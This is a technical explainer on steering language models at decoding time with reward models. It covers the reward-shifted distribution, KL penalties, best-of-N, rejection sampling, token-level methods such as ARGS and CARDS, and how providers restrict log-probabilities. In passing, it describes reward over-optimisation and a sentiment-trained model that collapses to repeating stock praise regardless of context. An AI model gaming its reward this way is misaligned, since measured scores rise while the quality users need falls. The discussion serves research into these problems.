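# Steering a language model while it writes: sampling from reward-shifted distributions, and the cost in fluency and speed

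## How language models choose words, and where a reward can enter

Reward-guided decoding methods steer a language model while it writes. They leave the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged and use a separate score, the reward, to make some outputs more likely. The reward can represent helpfulness, politeness, the absence of insults, or anything else that can be expressed as a number. Researchers also call this approach inference-time alignment, inference being the stage at which a finished model answers prompts. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) contrasts it with the traditional alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which changes the weights. The frozen model is called the base model, and π_ref is the usual symbol for its probabilities.

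### From logits to the next word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt x and the prefix, meaning the part of the response written so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The system draws the next token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, or model call. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

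Suppose the prefix is "The soup was" and there are only three possible next tokens: "good" with a logit of 2, "cold" with 1 and "awful" with 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "good" rises to 87 percent, and at a temperature of 2 it falls to 51 percent. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so k = 2 removes "awful" and gives "good" 73 percent and "cold" 27 percent. Both settings use only the model's own scores for the tokens, while a reward adds outside information about which text is better.

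### Reward models

The outside information usually comes from comparisons. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. A reward model, typically a language model that outputs a single score in place of next-token probabilities, then learns to score the preferred response, y_w, above the losing one, y_l. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

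loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The value of σ is the estimated probability that an annotator prefers y_w. If y_w scores 2 points higher than the other response, that probability is 88 percent and the loss is 0.13. If y_w scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other response's.

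The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore means little without the scores of the alternatives. The comparisons are also between finished responses, so they don't determine what score a half-written one should get.

### What fine-tuning changes

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard RLHF procedure in three stages. Developers first train the language model on good example answers, then train a reward model on comparisons between responses, and finally use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model's weights so that its responses score higher. The last stage includes a penalty on KL divergence, because a model optimized for the score without limit drifts away from normal language.

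KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute KL(p‖q), take the logarithm of p/q for each outcome and average the results, weighting each outcome by its probability under p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the base model answers a question "yes" half the time and the steered model answers "yes" 90 percent of the time:

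KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. A steered model that always answered "yes" would have a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, from this base model. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping p and q in the first example gives 0.51 nats. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at its successive tokens, so a shift of 0.01 nats at each of 200 tokens adds up to 2 nats.

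RLHF looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

The parameter β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Chittepu and colleagues say the penalty preserves the quality of the language and guards against over-optimisation, in which the measured reward rises while the quality it stands for falls. A small β makes the penalty weak, so the reward steers the model strongly. The exact solution multiplies the base model's probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Steered decoding tries to reach this reward-shifted distribution without training. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses 1/β in place of β, so in its formulas a large β means strong steering.

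Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It rearranges the solution above to replace the reward with the ratio of the new model's probability to the base model's, then trains on the annotated pairs by ordinary supervised learning. This is simpler than reinforcement learning, but as Rashid and colleagues point out, both methods still require fine-tuning the language model or a copy of it, and both produce a set of weights for one base model and one objective.

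### Three places where a reward can act

A decoder that leaves the weights alone can apply the reward to each token, to each segment of text, or to finished responses.

At the level of tokens, it adds a bonus to the log-probability of each candidate before the draw. Chittepu and colleagues write the common rule as

score(token) = log π_ref(token | x, prefix) + w · r(x, prefix + token)

and a softmax over these scores gives the new probabilities. The weight w does the work of 1/β. In the soup example, a bonus of 1 for "cold" and 0 for the other two lifts "cold" from 24 to 47 percent, level with "good". Scoring a whole vocabulary at every step would be slow, so Rashid and colleagues take the base model's top k tokens, score only the k prefixes that these would produce, and sample among them.

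A segment can be a sentence or a block of a fixed number of tokens. The base model generates each segment as usual, and the reward is then used to determine whether to keep it. For example, *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) describes Energy-Based Decoding, which generates a response block by block using Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler repeatedly proposes new text and accepts or rejects it by a rule that depends on the reward. Across five models and six benchmarks, this method outperformed decoding the same frozen models directly.

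Two classic procedures apply a reward to finished responses. Best-of-N draws N complete responses to the same prompt from the base model, scores them with a reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. Rejection sampling draws one response at a time and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper limit on the reward. It keeps drawing until it accepts a response.

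A reward that acts on tokens can redirect a response before it goes wrong, but it has to score fragments. A reward that acts on finished responses scores the kind of text its training data contained, but most of the text it scores is discarded. At all three levels, the candidates come from the base model, a limit that *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) calls fundamental for methods based on sampling. If the base model gives a correct answer once in a million attempts, the best of 16 responses will almost certainly be wrong, however good the reward model is.

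### Why steer at all

Steering is attractive mainly because objectives change more often than models do. Chittepu and colleagues note that developers may have to repeat an expensive fine-tuning run for each application, user population and revision of the safety requirements. With a steered decoder, a clinic and a publisher of children's books could share one base model and attach different rewards, and either could change the steering strength between requests.

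Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, add that fine-tuning can overwrite knowledge the model already had, and that outsiders cannot fine-tune a model whose weights are private. They concede that computation is now a weaker argument against fine-tuning, because adapters (small sets of extra weights that developers train in place of the full model) greatly reduce the computation needed. Fine-tuning with adapters still requires training data and access to the model. The survey also lists slower responses and poorer performance on unfamiliar or adversarial prompts among the open problems of methods that skip training, such as steering.

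Steering avoids a training run for the language model, but someone still has to train the reward model. Rashid and colleagues argue that the reward model can be much smaller than the model it steers, and that it can guide any base model, alone or in combination with other rewards. Pan and colleagues are more cautious about reuse, because methods that act during decoding often depend on a particular vocabulary, which tends to limit them to models from the same series. A reward model that scores finished text doesn't depend on the language model's vocabulary, so the claim about reuse holds best for best-of-N.

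### Who can do it

Best-of-N needs only finished text. According to OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, a single request can return up to 128 responses. Token-level steering needs the probabilities of the candidate tokens at each step and a way to make the model continue from the token the decoder chose.

The same OpenAI interface has options that come close. One returns log-probabilities for the output tokens. Another, logit_bias, adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. This is the crudest form of token-level steering, because the bonus stays the same throughout the request, whatever the prefix. Newer models largely lack these options. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* allows both only when reasoning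 effort, the setting for how much a model deliberates before it answers, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not.

Anthropic is stricter. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and logit bias, and Claude models from version 4.7 on reject any temperature below 1. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October, can also reject a request in which the developer supplies the response's opening words. Such a rejection prevents the developer from working around these limits by choosing one token, sending the longer prefix back and asking for the next.

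In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that log-probabilities were available for the Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Later, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A reply said that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but this one agrees with what J_Kvt observed.

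Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, don't have this barrier, because anyone who runs one on their own machines can see every logit at every step. Some companies that host these models return part of the list. LangChain, a software library for building on language models, documents an option to get the top log-probabilities at each step from two such hosts, Together and Fireworks. A top-k decoder can work from a partial list if the host also lets it set the prefix. In practice, users of open-weight models and the providers themselves can steer at the token level, while outside developers who build on the leading closed models must mostly work with whole responses.

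### From classifiers to rewards

The idea predates today's chat assistants. At each step, PPLM (Dathathri and colleagues, 2019) shifted the language model's internal activations slightly to raise the score of a topic or sentiment classifier. GeDi (Krause and colleagues, 2020) used a small language model to compare how probable each next token was in wanted and in unwanted text, and reweighted the large model's probabilities accordingly. FUDGE (Yang and Klein, 2021), which *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) still cites, trained a classifier to predict from a prefix whether the finished text would have a given attribute, then multiplied each candidate token's probability by that prediction. Once RLHF had made reward models common, Deng and Raffel (2023), Khanov and colleagues (2024) and Mudgal and colleagues (2024) replaced the classifier with a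 reward. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the result as an inference-time analogue of RLHF. It singles out GenARM (2025) for training its reward model to guide individual tokens, whereas earlier decoders applied models built for whole responses to partial ones. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) tries to intervene less often by inserting steering tokens at only a few positions. It chooses them using the reward model's gradients, which show how a small change in the text would change the score.

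## The reward-shifted distribution

The RLHF objective can serve steered decoding as well. For a given prompt x, it scores a model π by

J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Exactly one distribution makes J as large as possible, the reward-shifted distribution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) call π\* the "reward-shifted" distribution in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*. Others call it the tilted distribution. Each additional point of reward multiplies a response's weight by exp(1/β), but the weight is also proportional to the base model's probability, so garbled text with a high reward can still be very unlikely.

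### Deriving the optimum

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this formula in a few lines. The steps below omit the prompt x because it stays fixed.

The KL divergence is itself an average under π, so both terms of the objective fit under a single average:

J(π) = average under π of [ r(y) − β · log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

The next step takes −β outside the average and writes r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β). The two logarithms then combine:

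J(π) = −β · average under π of log( π(y) / [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

The product in square brackets is never negative, but over all responses it sums to Z instead of one. It therefore equals Z · π\*(y). Substituting this and separating out log Z gives

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π\*)

The first term is the same for every π. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J reaches its maximum only at π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof and notes that it also justifies variational inference, a standard technique for approximating distributions that are too complicated to compute.

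Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves π\* unchanged, because the numerator and Z change by the same factor. It therefore doesn't matter that training on comparisons leaves this amount undetermined. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β that suits one reward model may steer much too strongly with another whose scores are more spread out.

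### An example with four responses

Suppose a model writes two-token responses. The first token is "a" with probability 0.8 or "b" with probability 0.2. After "a", the second token is "c" with probability 0.9 or "d" with probability 0.1. After "b", "c" and "d" are equally likely. The reward is 1 if the response ends in "d" and 0 otherwise, and β is about 0.455, so exp(1/β) is 9.

| Response | Base probability | exp(r/β) | Product | Probability under π\* |
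|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.295 |
| ad | 0.08 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.295 |
| bc | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.041 |
| bd | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.369 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | Z = 2.44 | 1.000 |

The share of responses that end in "d" rises from 0.18 to 0.664. The share that begin with "b" also rises, from 0.2 to 0.41, although the reward depends only on the last token. A left-to-right decoder must therefore account for the second token when it chooses the first.

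*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a short formula for the distance between π\* and the base model:

KL(π\*‖π_ref) = (average reward under π\*)/β − log Z

In the example this is 0.664 · 2.197 − 0.892, or about 0.567 nats.

### The normalising constant

In the example, Z is a sum of four terms. For real text, it has one term for every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different responses of 20 tokens, and each would need its own base probability and its own reward. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call Z intractable for this reason. They add that every prompt has a different Z. (Like Rashid and colleagues, they use 1/β in place of β.)

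Z is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the base model, so sampling can estimate it. The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off because a few rare responses may contribute most of Z. If one response in a million has an exp(r/β) of ten million, it contributes 10 to Z, and a sample of 1,000 responses will miss it 99.9 percent of the time.

Many methods avoid the problem because Z cancels when they compare two responses to the same prompt:

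π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

In the example, "bd" is nine times as probable as "bc" under π\*, whatever the value of Z, because Z cancels in the ratio. DPO uses this cancellation in training, and Markov chain Monte Carlo uses it in decoding. Token-level decoders compute a normalising sum at each step, but as Rashid and colleagues point out, the sum covers only the candidates for the next token. This makes it easy to compute, but dividing by it at every step produces π\* only if the prefix scores are right.

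### Weak and strong steering

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and π\* approaches the base model. As β shrinks, π\* concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. In the example, when β is 1, responses that end in "d" have a total probability of 0.374, and π\* is 0.104 nats from the base model. When β is 0.2, their probability is 0.970 and the distance is 1.536 nats. As β approaches 0, only "ad" and "bd" remain, with probabilities of 0.44 and 0.56. Their ratio is 4 to 5, as in the base model, because they have the same reward.

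Setting β to exactly zero removes the penalty. A model that always writes "bd" then scores as well as one that always writes "ad" or any mixture of the two, so nothing preserves the base model's proportions. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the usual outcome "distribution collapse". If one response has the highest reward, the optimal model writes only that response. They stress that a perfect reward would not prevent this, because any probability on a slightly worse response lowers the average reward.

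*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes this effect in a model trained for positive sentiment with no limit on its KL divergence. The model learned to produce phrases like "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of the context.

### Hard constraints

Some requirements are absolute. A rule that every response must obey corresponds to a reward of 0 for obeying it and minus infinity for breaking it. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so responses that break the rule disappear and the rest keep their relative probabilities:

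π\*(y) = π_ref(y | y obeys the rule)

Z is now the probability that the base model obeys the rule, and β has no effect. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Texts with a curse word get a probability of zero, and the probability of every other text is divided by Z. In the two-token example, Z is 0.18 for the rule "end in d", and the two texts that obey it get 44 and 56 percent, the same as in the limit of small β.

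Z can be tiny even for a rule that is easy to state. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, 2025) asked Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, for a one-sentence story without the letter "e". Only 6 of 10,000 responses avoided the letter and ran to the full 32 tokens, so Z was about 0.0006. If the base model gives no probability to texts that obey the rule, Z is zero and π\* doesn't exist.

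### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret π\* as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Subtracting a constant from the rewards so that the highest is 0 leaves π\* unchanged and puts exp(r/β) between 0 and 1. This factor can then serve as the probability that an imaginary judge approves the response, and π\* is the distribution of the base model's responses given that the judge approved them.

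In the example, the judge approves every response that ends in "d" and one in nine of the others. It therefore approves 0.18 + 0.82/9, or 27.1 percent, of all responses. Those ending in "d" make up 0.18/0.271 of the approved responses, which is the same share of 0.664 as before. Drawing responses until the judge approves one is the rejection sampling of the previous section, and it takes 1/0.271, or about 3.7, draws on average. Rohatgi and colleagues show that in general the number of draws grows with the largest value of π\*(y)/π_ref(y) for any response. Here the largest value is 9/2.44, or about 3.7, for both "ad" and "bd".

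Korbak and colleagues see this reading as useful in practice because it separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it. Fine-tuning is a form of variational inference, which searches for the weights whose distribution is closest to the posterior, while decoding methods are ways of sampling from the posterior. When a steered model writes bad text, either the reward defines the wrong target or the method fails to reach the right one, and a better sampler helps only in the second case. They admit that the theory offers little help in choosing settings such as β and doesn't yet explain why average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in a 2022 RLHF experiment by Bai and colleagues.

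### How far a sampler falls short

The last line of the derivation also measures how well any other sampler does. At π\* the divergence is zero, so the best possible score is β · log Z. Subtracting the score of another sampler π leaves

J(π\*) − J(π) = β · KL(π‖π\*)

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, call this difference regret and use it to judge trained models. Rohatgi and colleagues apply it to decoders and conclude that achieving low regret and sampling accurately from π\* are the same goal.

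The table below compares five samplers in the two-token example, still with a β of 0.455. Best-of-5 breaks ties at random.

| Sampler | Average reward | KL from base model (nats) | Objective J | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.180 | 0 | 0.180 | 0.226 |
| Always "bd" | 1 | 2.303 | −0.048 | 0.454 |
| Base model conditioned on ending in "d" | 1 | 1.715 | 0.220 | 0.186 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.629 | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.001 |
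| π\* | 0.664 | 0.567 | 0.406 | 0 |

### The best response and best-of-N

A sampler that always writes "bd" gets the highest reward but scores lower than the unsteered base model, because the base model writes "bd" only 10 percent of the time. Sampling from π\* is therefore a different task from searching for the response with the highest reward.

Search makes sense when a user cares only about the single best output, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge may be the case in translation or summarisation. They argue that the full distribution is still useful then, because it shows how uncertain the model is and because decoding procedures that use all of it often improve on its single most probable output. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which algorithms designed to maximise reward obtain less of it than algorithms designed to sample, even with perfect scores for every prefix.

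Best-of-N comes much closer to π\* in the table, partly because the example has only two levels of reward. With two levels, best-of-N always produces a reward-shifted distribution, though usually for a slightly different β. The target exp(1/β) is 9, while best-of-5 gives 7.7 and best-of-6 gives 10.4.

With three or more reward levels, best-of-N no longer matches π\*, because it uses only the order of the rewards while π\* also depends on their size. For example, if three equally likely responses have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, best-of-2 returns them 11, 33 and 56 percent of the time. At a β of 1, π\* gives them probabilities of 9, 24 and 67 percent. If the highest reward rises from 2 to 10, the best-of-2 percentages stay the same, but π\* gives the top response a probability of more than 99.9 percent.

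Best-of-N can come closer to the tilted distribution π\* if the number of responses is drawn at random instead of fixed. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* studies a version of this called Best-of-Poisson. Its trade-off between reward and KL divergence is almost the same as that of π\*, with negligible overhead. However, this result is for rewards converted to percentiles, and the conversion discards how far apart the rewards are, which π\* would otherwise use.

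### Can decoding replace fine-tuning?

The case for replacing fine-tuning with steered decoding rests on four premises:

1. Fine-tuning aims at π\*.
2. A decoder can sample from π\*.
3. The reward measures what people want from the response.
4. The extra computation for each response is affordable.

If all four are true, a decoder can do what fine-tuning is supposed to do without changing the base model's weights. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a version of this argument in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner*. They say their decoder can "recover the RLHF optimal solution without actually obtaining it", that is, without training the large model.

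Rejection sampling establishes the second premise in principle, since it samples exactly from π\* whenever the reward has a known upper limit. The fourth premise is harder to satisfy, because Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound for algorithms that can only draw whole responses. In the worst case, the number of draws must grow at least as fast as the smaller of exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the highest possible reward, and the largest value of π\*(y)/π_ref(y). Both can be enormous when β is small. The bound also applies to training, but a training run makes its draws once, while a decoder must draw again for every response.

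The third premise matters equally to both approaches if they use the same reward, because the benefit of approximating π\* more closely depends on the quality of the reward that defines π\*.

### Do trained models reach the target?

Rafailov and colleagues prove the first premise for the objective itself, showing that π\* is the only optimum among all possible distributions over responses. The two approaches share this target only if they share the base model, the reward and β. RLHF usually starts from a model already trained on example answers, so a decoder that steers the raw pre-trained model has a different target, even with the same reward.

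The premise also does not cover some kinds of fine-tuning. Ordinary supervised training fits the model to the distribution of its example texts. Korbak and colleagues describe another method, generative distributional control, which minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction and gets results comparable to those of RLHF.

Even when training aims at π\*, it may be unable to reach it. A language model can represent only the distributions that some setting of its weights produces, and Korbak and colleagues warn that π\* may not be among them. Theoretical work often assumes that the model can represent π\*, an assumption Foster and colleagues call policy realizability. They point out that even for a simple family of models, the tilted distribution may have no explicit token-by-token form. The same weights also have to work for all prompts, although training covers only a sample of them.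 A decoder instead applies the reward separately to each prompt.

Optimisation adds its own errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, "one approximate optimizer" of the objective. PPO estimates from samples which changes to the model would raise the reward, and it limits the size of each update. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that RLHF approaches the Bayesian posterior only as training converges. It adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen threshold. A run that stops early may not be at the optimum for any β.

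PPO in effect minimises KL(π‖π\*), which penalises a model heavily for writing responses that are rare under π\*, and less for omitting responses that are common under it. In the two-token example, the sampler that always writes "bd" has a divergence of only 0.997 nats from π\* in this direction. In the other direction, KL(π\*‖π) is infinite, because the sampler never writes three responses that π\* includes. A fine-tuned model can therefore score fairly well on the objective after losing much of the variety in π\*. Zhao and colleagues detect this loss by calculating upper and lower bounds on log Z, from which they can estimate the divergence in both directions. The upper bound requires at least one exact sample from π\*, which is not always available.

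DPO and RLHF with PPO have the same ideal optimum, π\*, for the same reward and β. Rashid and colleagues write that the two methods produce the same model, but the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, suggest that this isn't true in practice. DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO, and its summaries and dialogue responses were as good or better. If both methods had reached π\*, their results would have been the same.

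The same uncertainty affects decoders that rely on a trained model. Li, Wu and colleagues use DPO to train a small model of at most half a billion parameters, which then guides a base model of up to 13 billion. Their proof that the decoder samples from π\* assumes that the small model has reached its own optimum. They concede that whether it has done so depends on the details of its training and is hard to verify, because the reward function is unknown.

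An exact sampler from π\* would beat any trained model π on the objective by β · KL(π‖π\*), but the reward in that objective is the measured reward, not the true one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties yielded more measured reward at the same divergence from the base model, but no more true reward. A decoder that samples exactly from π\* could likewise outscore a fine-tuned model without writing better responses, so only a direct comparison of their outputs can show whether it is a good replacement.

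## From whole responses to next-token probabilities

The reward-shifted distribution π\* assigns a probability to each complete response, but a language model writes one token at a time. A decoder that samples from π\* therefore needs the next-token probabilities that π\* implies for every prefix. The exact formula for them contains a quantity that takes too much computation to calculate. Token-level methods differ mainly in what they substitute for that quantity.

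### The exact rule

The probability that a response from π\* begins with a certain prefix is the sum of π\* over all responses that begin that way. The base model's probability of the prefix is a common factor of every term in this sum. What remains is the average of exp(r/β) over the ways in which the base model might finish the response, divided by Z. This average is the value function V, so

π\*(prefix) = π_ref(prefix) · V(prefix) / Z

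Dividing this expression for the longer prefix by the same expression for the shorter one gives the probability of the next token:

π\*(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) · V(prefix + token) / V(prefix)

V(prefix) is the same for every candidate token, so the decoder multiplies each token's probability by the value of the prefix extended by that token, then rescales the products to sum to one.

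In the two-token example, exp(r/β) is 9 for responses that end in "d" and 1 for the others. After "a", the base model writes "d" 10 percent of the time, so V(a) = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 9 = 1.8. After "b", it writes "d" half the time, so V(b) = 5. Multiplying the base model's first-token probabilities by V gives 0.8 · 1.8 = 1.44 for "a" and 0.2 · 5 = 1 for "b". Rescaling these to sum to 1 lowers the chance of "a" from 0.8 to 0.59. At the second token, the chance of "d" becomes 50 percent after "a" and 90 percent after "b". The share of responses that end in "d" is then 0.59 · 0.5 + 0.41 · 0.9 = 0.664, the same as under π\*.

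Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the correct probability for the whole response because the intermediate values of V cancel. The V in each step's numerator reappears in the next step's denominator, so the only V terms left are V of the full response, exp(r/β), divided by V of the empty prefix.

### Why the value function is hard to compute

The value of the empty prefix is Z. For a longer prefix, V is the same kind of sum over all possible continuations, and Rashid and colleagues note that the number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the text. Computing V exactly is therefore no easier than computing Z, and the decoder needs a new V for every candidate at every step.

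Sampling can estimate V. The decoder has the base model complete the response from each candidate token, scores the completions and averages exp(r/β) for each candidate. With 10 candidates at each of 128 steps, even one completion per candidate means 1,280 completions for one response. In *GenARM*, Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024) timed a method of this kind, Transfer-Q, on a model with 7 billion parameters. It took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, even with every completion cut off after 20 tokens. One completion also gives a poor estimate, because rare completions with high rewards can contribute most of V, as they do with Z.

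The exact value of a prefix is the average of exp(reward/β) over its completions. Exponentiating the average reward instead gives a different number. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Their average rewards are the same, but their exact values are 2.7 and 4.2 at a β of 1, and about 150 and 11,000 at a β of 0.2. The exact rule gives more weight to prefixes with a chance of an excellent ending, increasingly so as the steering gets stronger. When steering is weak, the two calculations give nearly the same result.

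Bobbili, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *PITA* when they compare decoders. They write the ideal score as β · log V, which has the same units as the reward, and note that controlled decoding, a 2023 method, learns a version without the regularisation, which is in effect the average reward. In the two-token example, the average rewards after "a" and "b" are 0.1 and 0.5, which give factors of 1.25 and 3 instead of 1.8 and 5. The chance of "a" is then 0.62, and the share of responses ending in "d" falls only slightly, from 66.4 to 65.0 percent.

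### The practical algorithm

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) describes a procedure that later token-level decoders largely share. At each step, the decoder takes the base model's k most probable next tokens and scores the prefix extended by each one. It adds w times that score to the token's log-probability, then samples the next token from a softmax over the k totals.

This procedure would sample exactly from π\* if the prefix score were β · log V, w were 1/β and k were the size of the vocabulary. Only the differences between the candidates' scores matter, so an error that is the same for all k candidates doesn't change the sampling probabilities.

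The cutoff at k removes some responses that π\* includes. At k = 1, the reward has no effect because there is only one candidate. Khanov and colleagues found little difference between 10 and 40 candidates. But in a summarisation test by Rashid and colleagues with a different scorer, the average reward fell by about 1.8 points when k rose from 10 to 15 at a weight of 1.5. Raising k brings the procedure closer to π\* only if the scores are good, because a larger k also includes more improbable tokens that the scorer may overrate.

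In their main experiments, Khanov and colleagues greedily choose the token with the highest total instead of drawing one at random. This method does not sample from π\*, even with perfect scores. In the two-token example, a greedy decoder with the exact values always starts with "a", because 0.59 is more than 0.41, so it can never write "bd", the most probable response under π\*.

### ARGS and its results

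ARGS scores prefixes with an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons between full responses. It requires no additional training and can use any existing reward model.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations in which annotators compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The base model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA fine-tuned on the preferred responses. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56 percent over greedy decoding without a reward. This is weak evidence of better text, since the same reward model steered the responses and scored them. The percentage also means little because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

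They also had GPT-4 compare responses to 300 prompts. It rated ARGS as good as or better than greedy decoding 64 percent of the time, but only 54 percent of the time against top-k sampling. ARGS lost the other 46 percent of the comparisons with top-k sampling, so it won more often than it lost only if fewer than 9 percent were ties. The sampling version of ARGS had a slightly lower reward than the greedy version, 6.56 against 6.87, and repeated itself less.

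On a second dataset, with a 1.3-billion-parameter base model, ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98, compared with 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. But when Xu and colleagues later tested 7-billion-parameter models on HH-RLHF, GPT-4 rated DPO above ARGS in 71 percent of comparisons.

### What full-response training leaves open

Rashid and colleagues argue that the problem with ARGS is how its reward model is trained. They treat the reward of a response as a sum of contributions from its tokens. Comparisons between full responses constrain only the total, so there are far more unknown contributions than equations to determine them. Rashid and colleagues prove that a reward model can minimize its training loss on full responses and still assign any score to a prefix.

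In their extreme case, every prefix scores zero and the whole reward arrives with the last token. The decoder then writes like the unsteered base model until the last token, which is the only one steering can change. In the two-token example, the chance of "a" stays at 0.8. The decoder still steers the second token correctly, so 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.9 = 0.58 of the responses end in "d". It falls 0.045 short of the best possible objective, compared with 0.001 for best-of-5.

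Arbitrary scores can also be worse than no scores at all. Nothing in the training data prevents the reward model from scoring "a" at 1 and "b" at 0, but those scores raise the chance of "a" to 97 percent and lower the share ending in "d" to 0.51.

The theorem shows what training permits, which may differ from what it produces. A neural network uses the same weights for fragments and full texts, so some of what it learns about good responses could carry over to fragments. To check, Rashid and colleagues cut pairs of human-written summaries to a quarter, half or three quarters of their length and asked two people which fragment looked more promising. A full-response reward model agreed with them on 50, 43 and 50 percent of these pairs, which is close to chance, and on 80 percent of the uncut pairs. The lower agreement on fragments fits the theory, but the test had only 40 pairs, or about 10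 per length before ties were removed, so a difference between 5 and 8 out of 10 could easily be chance.

### The reply: score complete segments

By contrast, Li, Wang and colleagues, who proposed Cascade Reward Sampling (CARDS) in 2024, report that ordinary reward models stay accurate on semantically complete segments, and their decoder calls the reward model only at the ends of such segments. This is compatible with the theorem. Unlike a fragment that stops mid-phrase, a passage that ends with a complete thought resembles a short response, which is the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The theorem doesn't show how much this resemblance helps, because it treats all prefixes alike.

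Xu and colleagues reject the reply and list CARDS with ARGS among the methods that misjudge partial responses, but their own measurements give the reply some support. Both methods used a full-response reward model, and neither matched DPO. With ties counted as half a win, ARGS scored 27 percent against DPO and CARDS scored 42 percent. CARDS also discards and rewrites segments that score badly, so scoring at better points in the text may explain only part of its improvement over ARGS.

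### Training a scorer for prefixes

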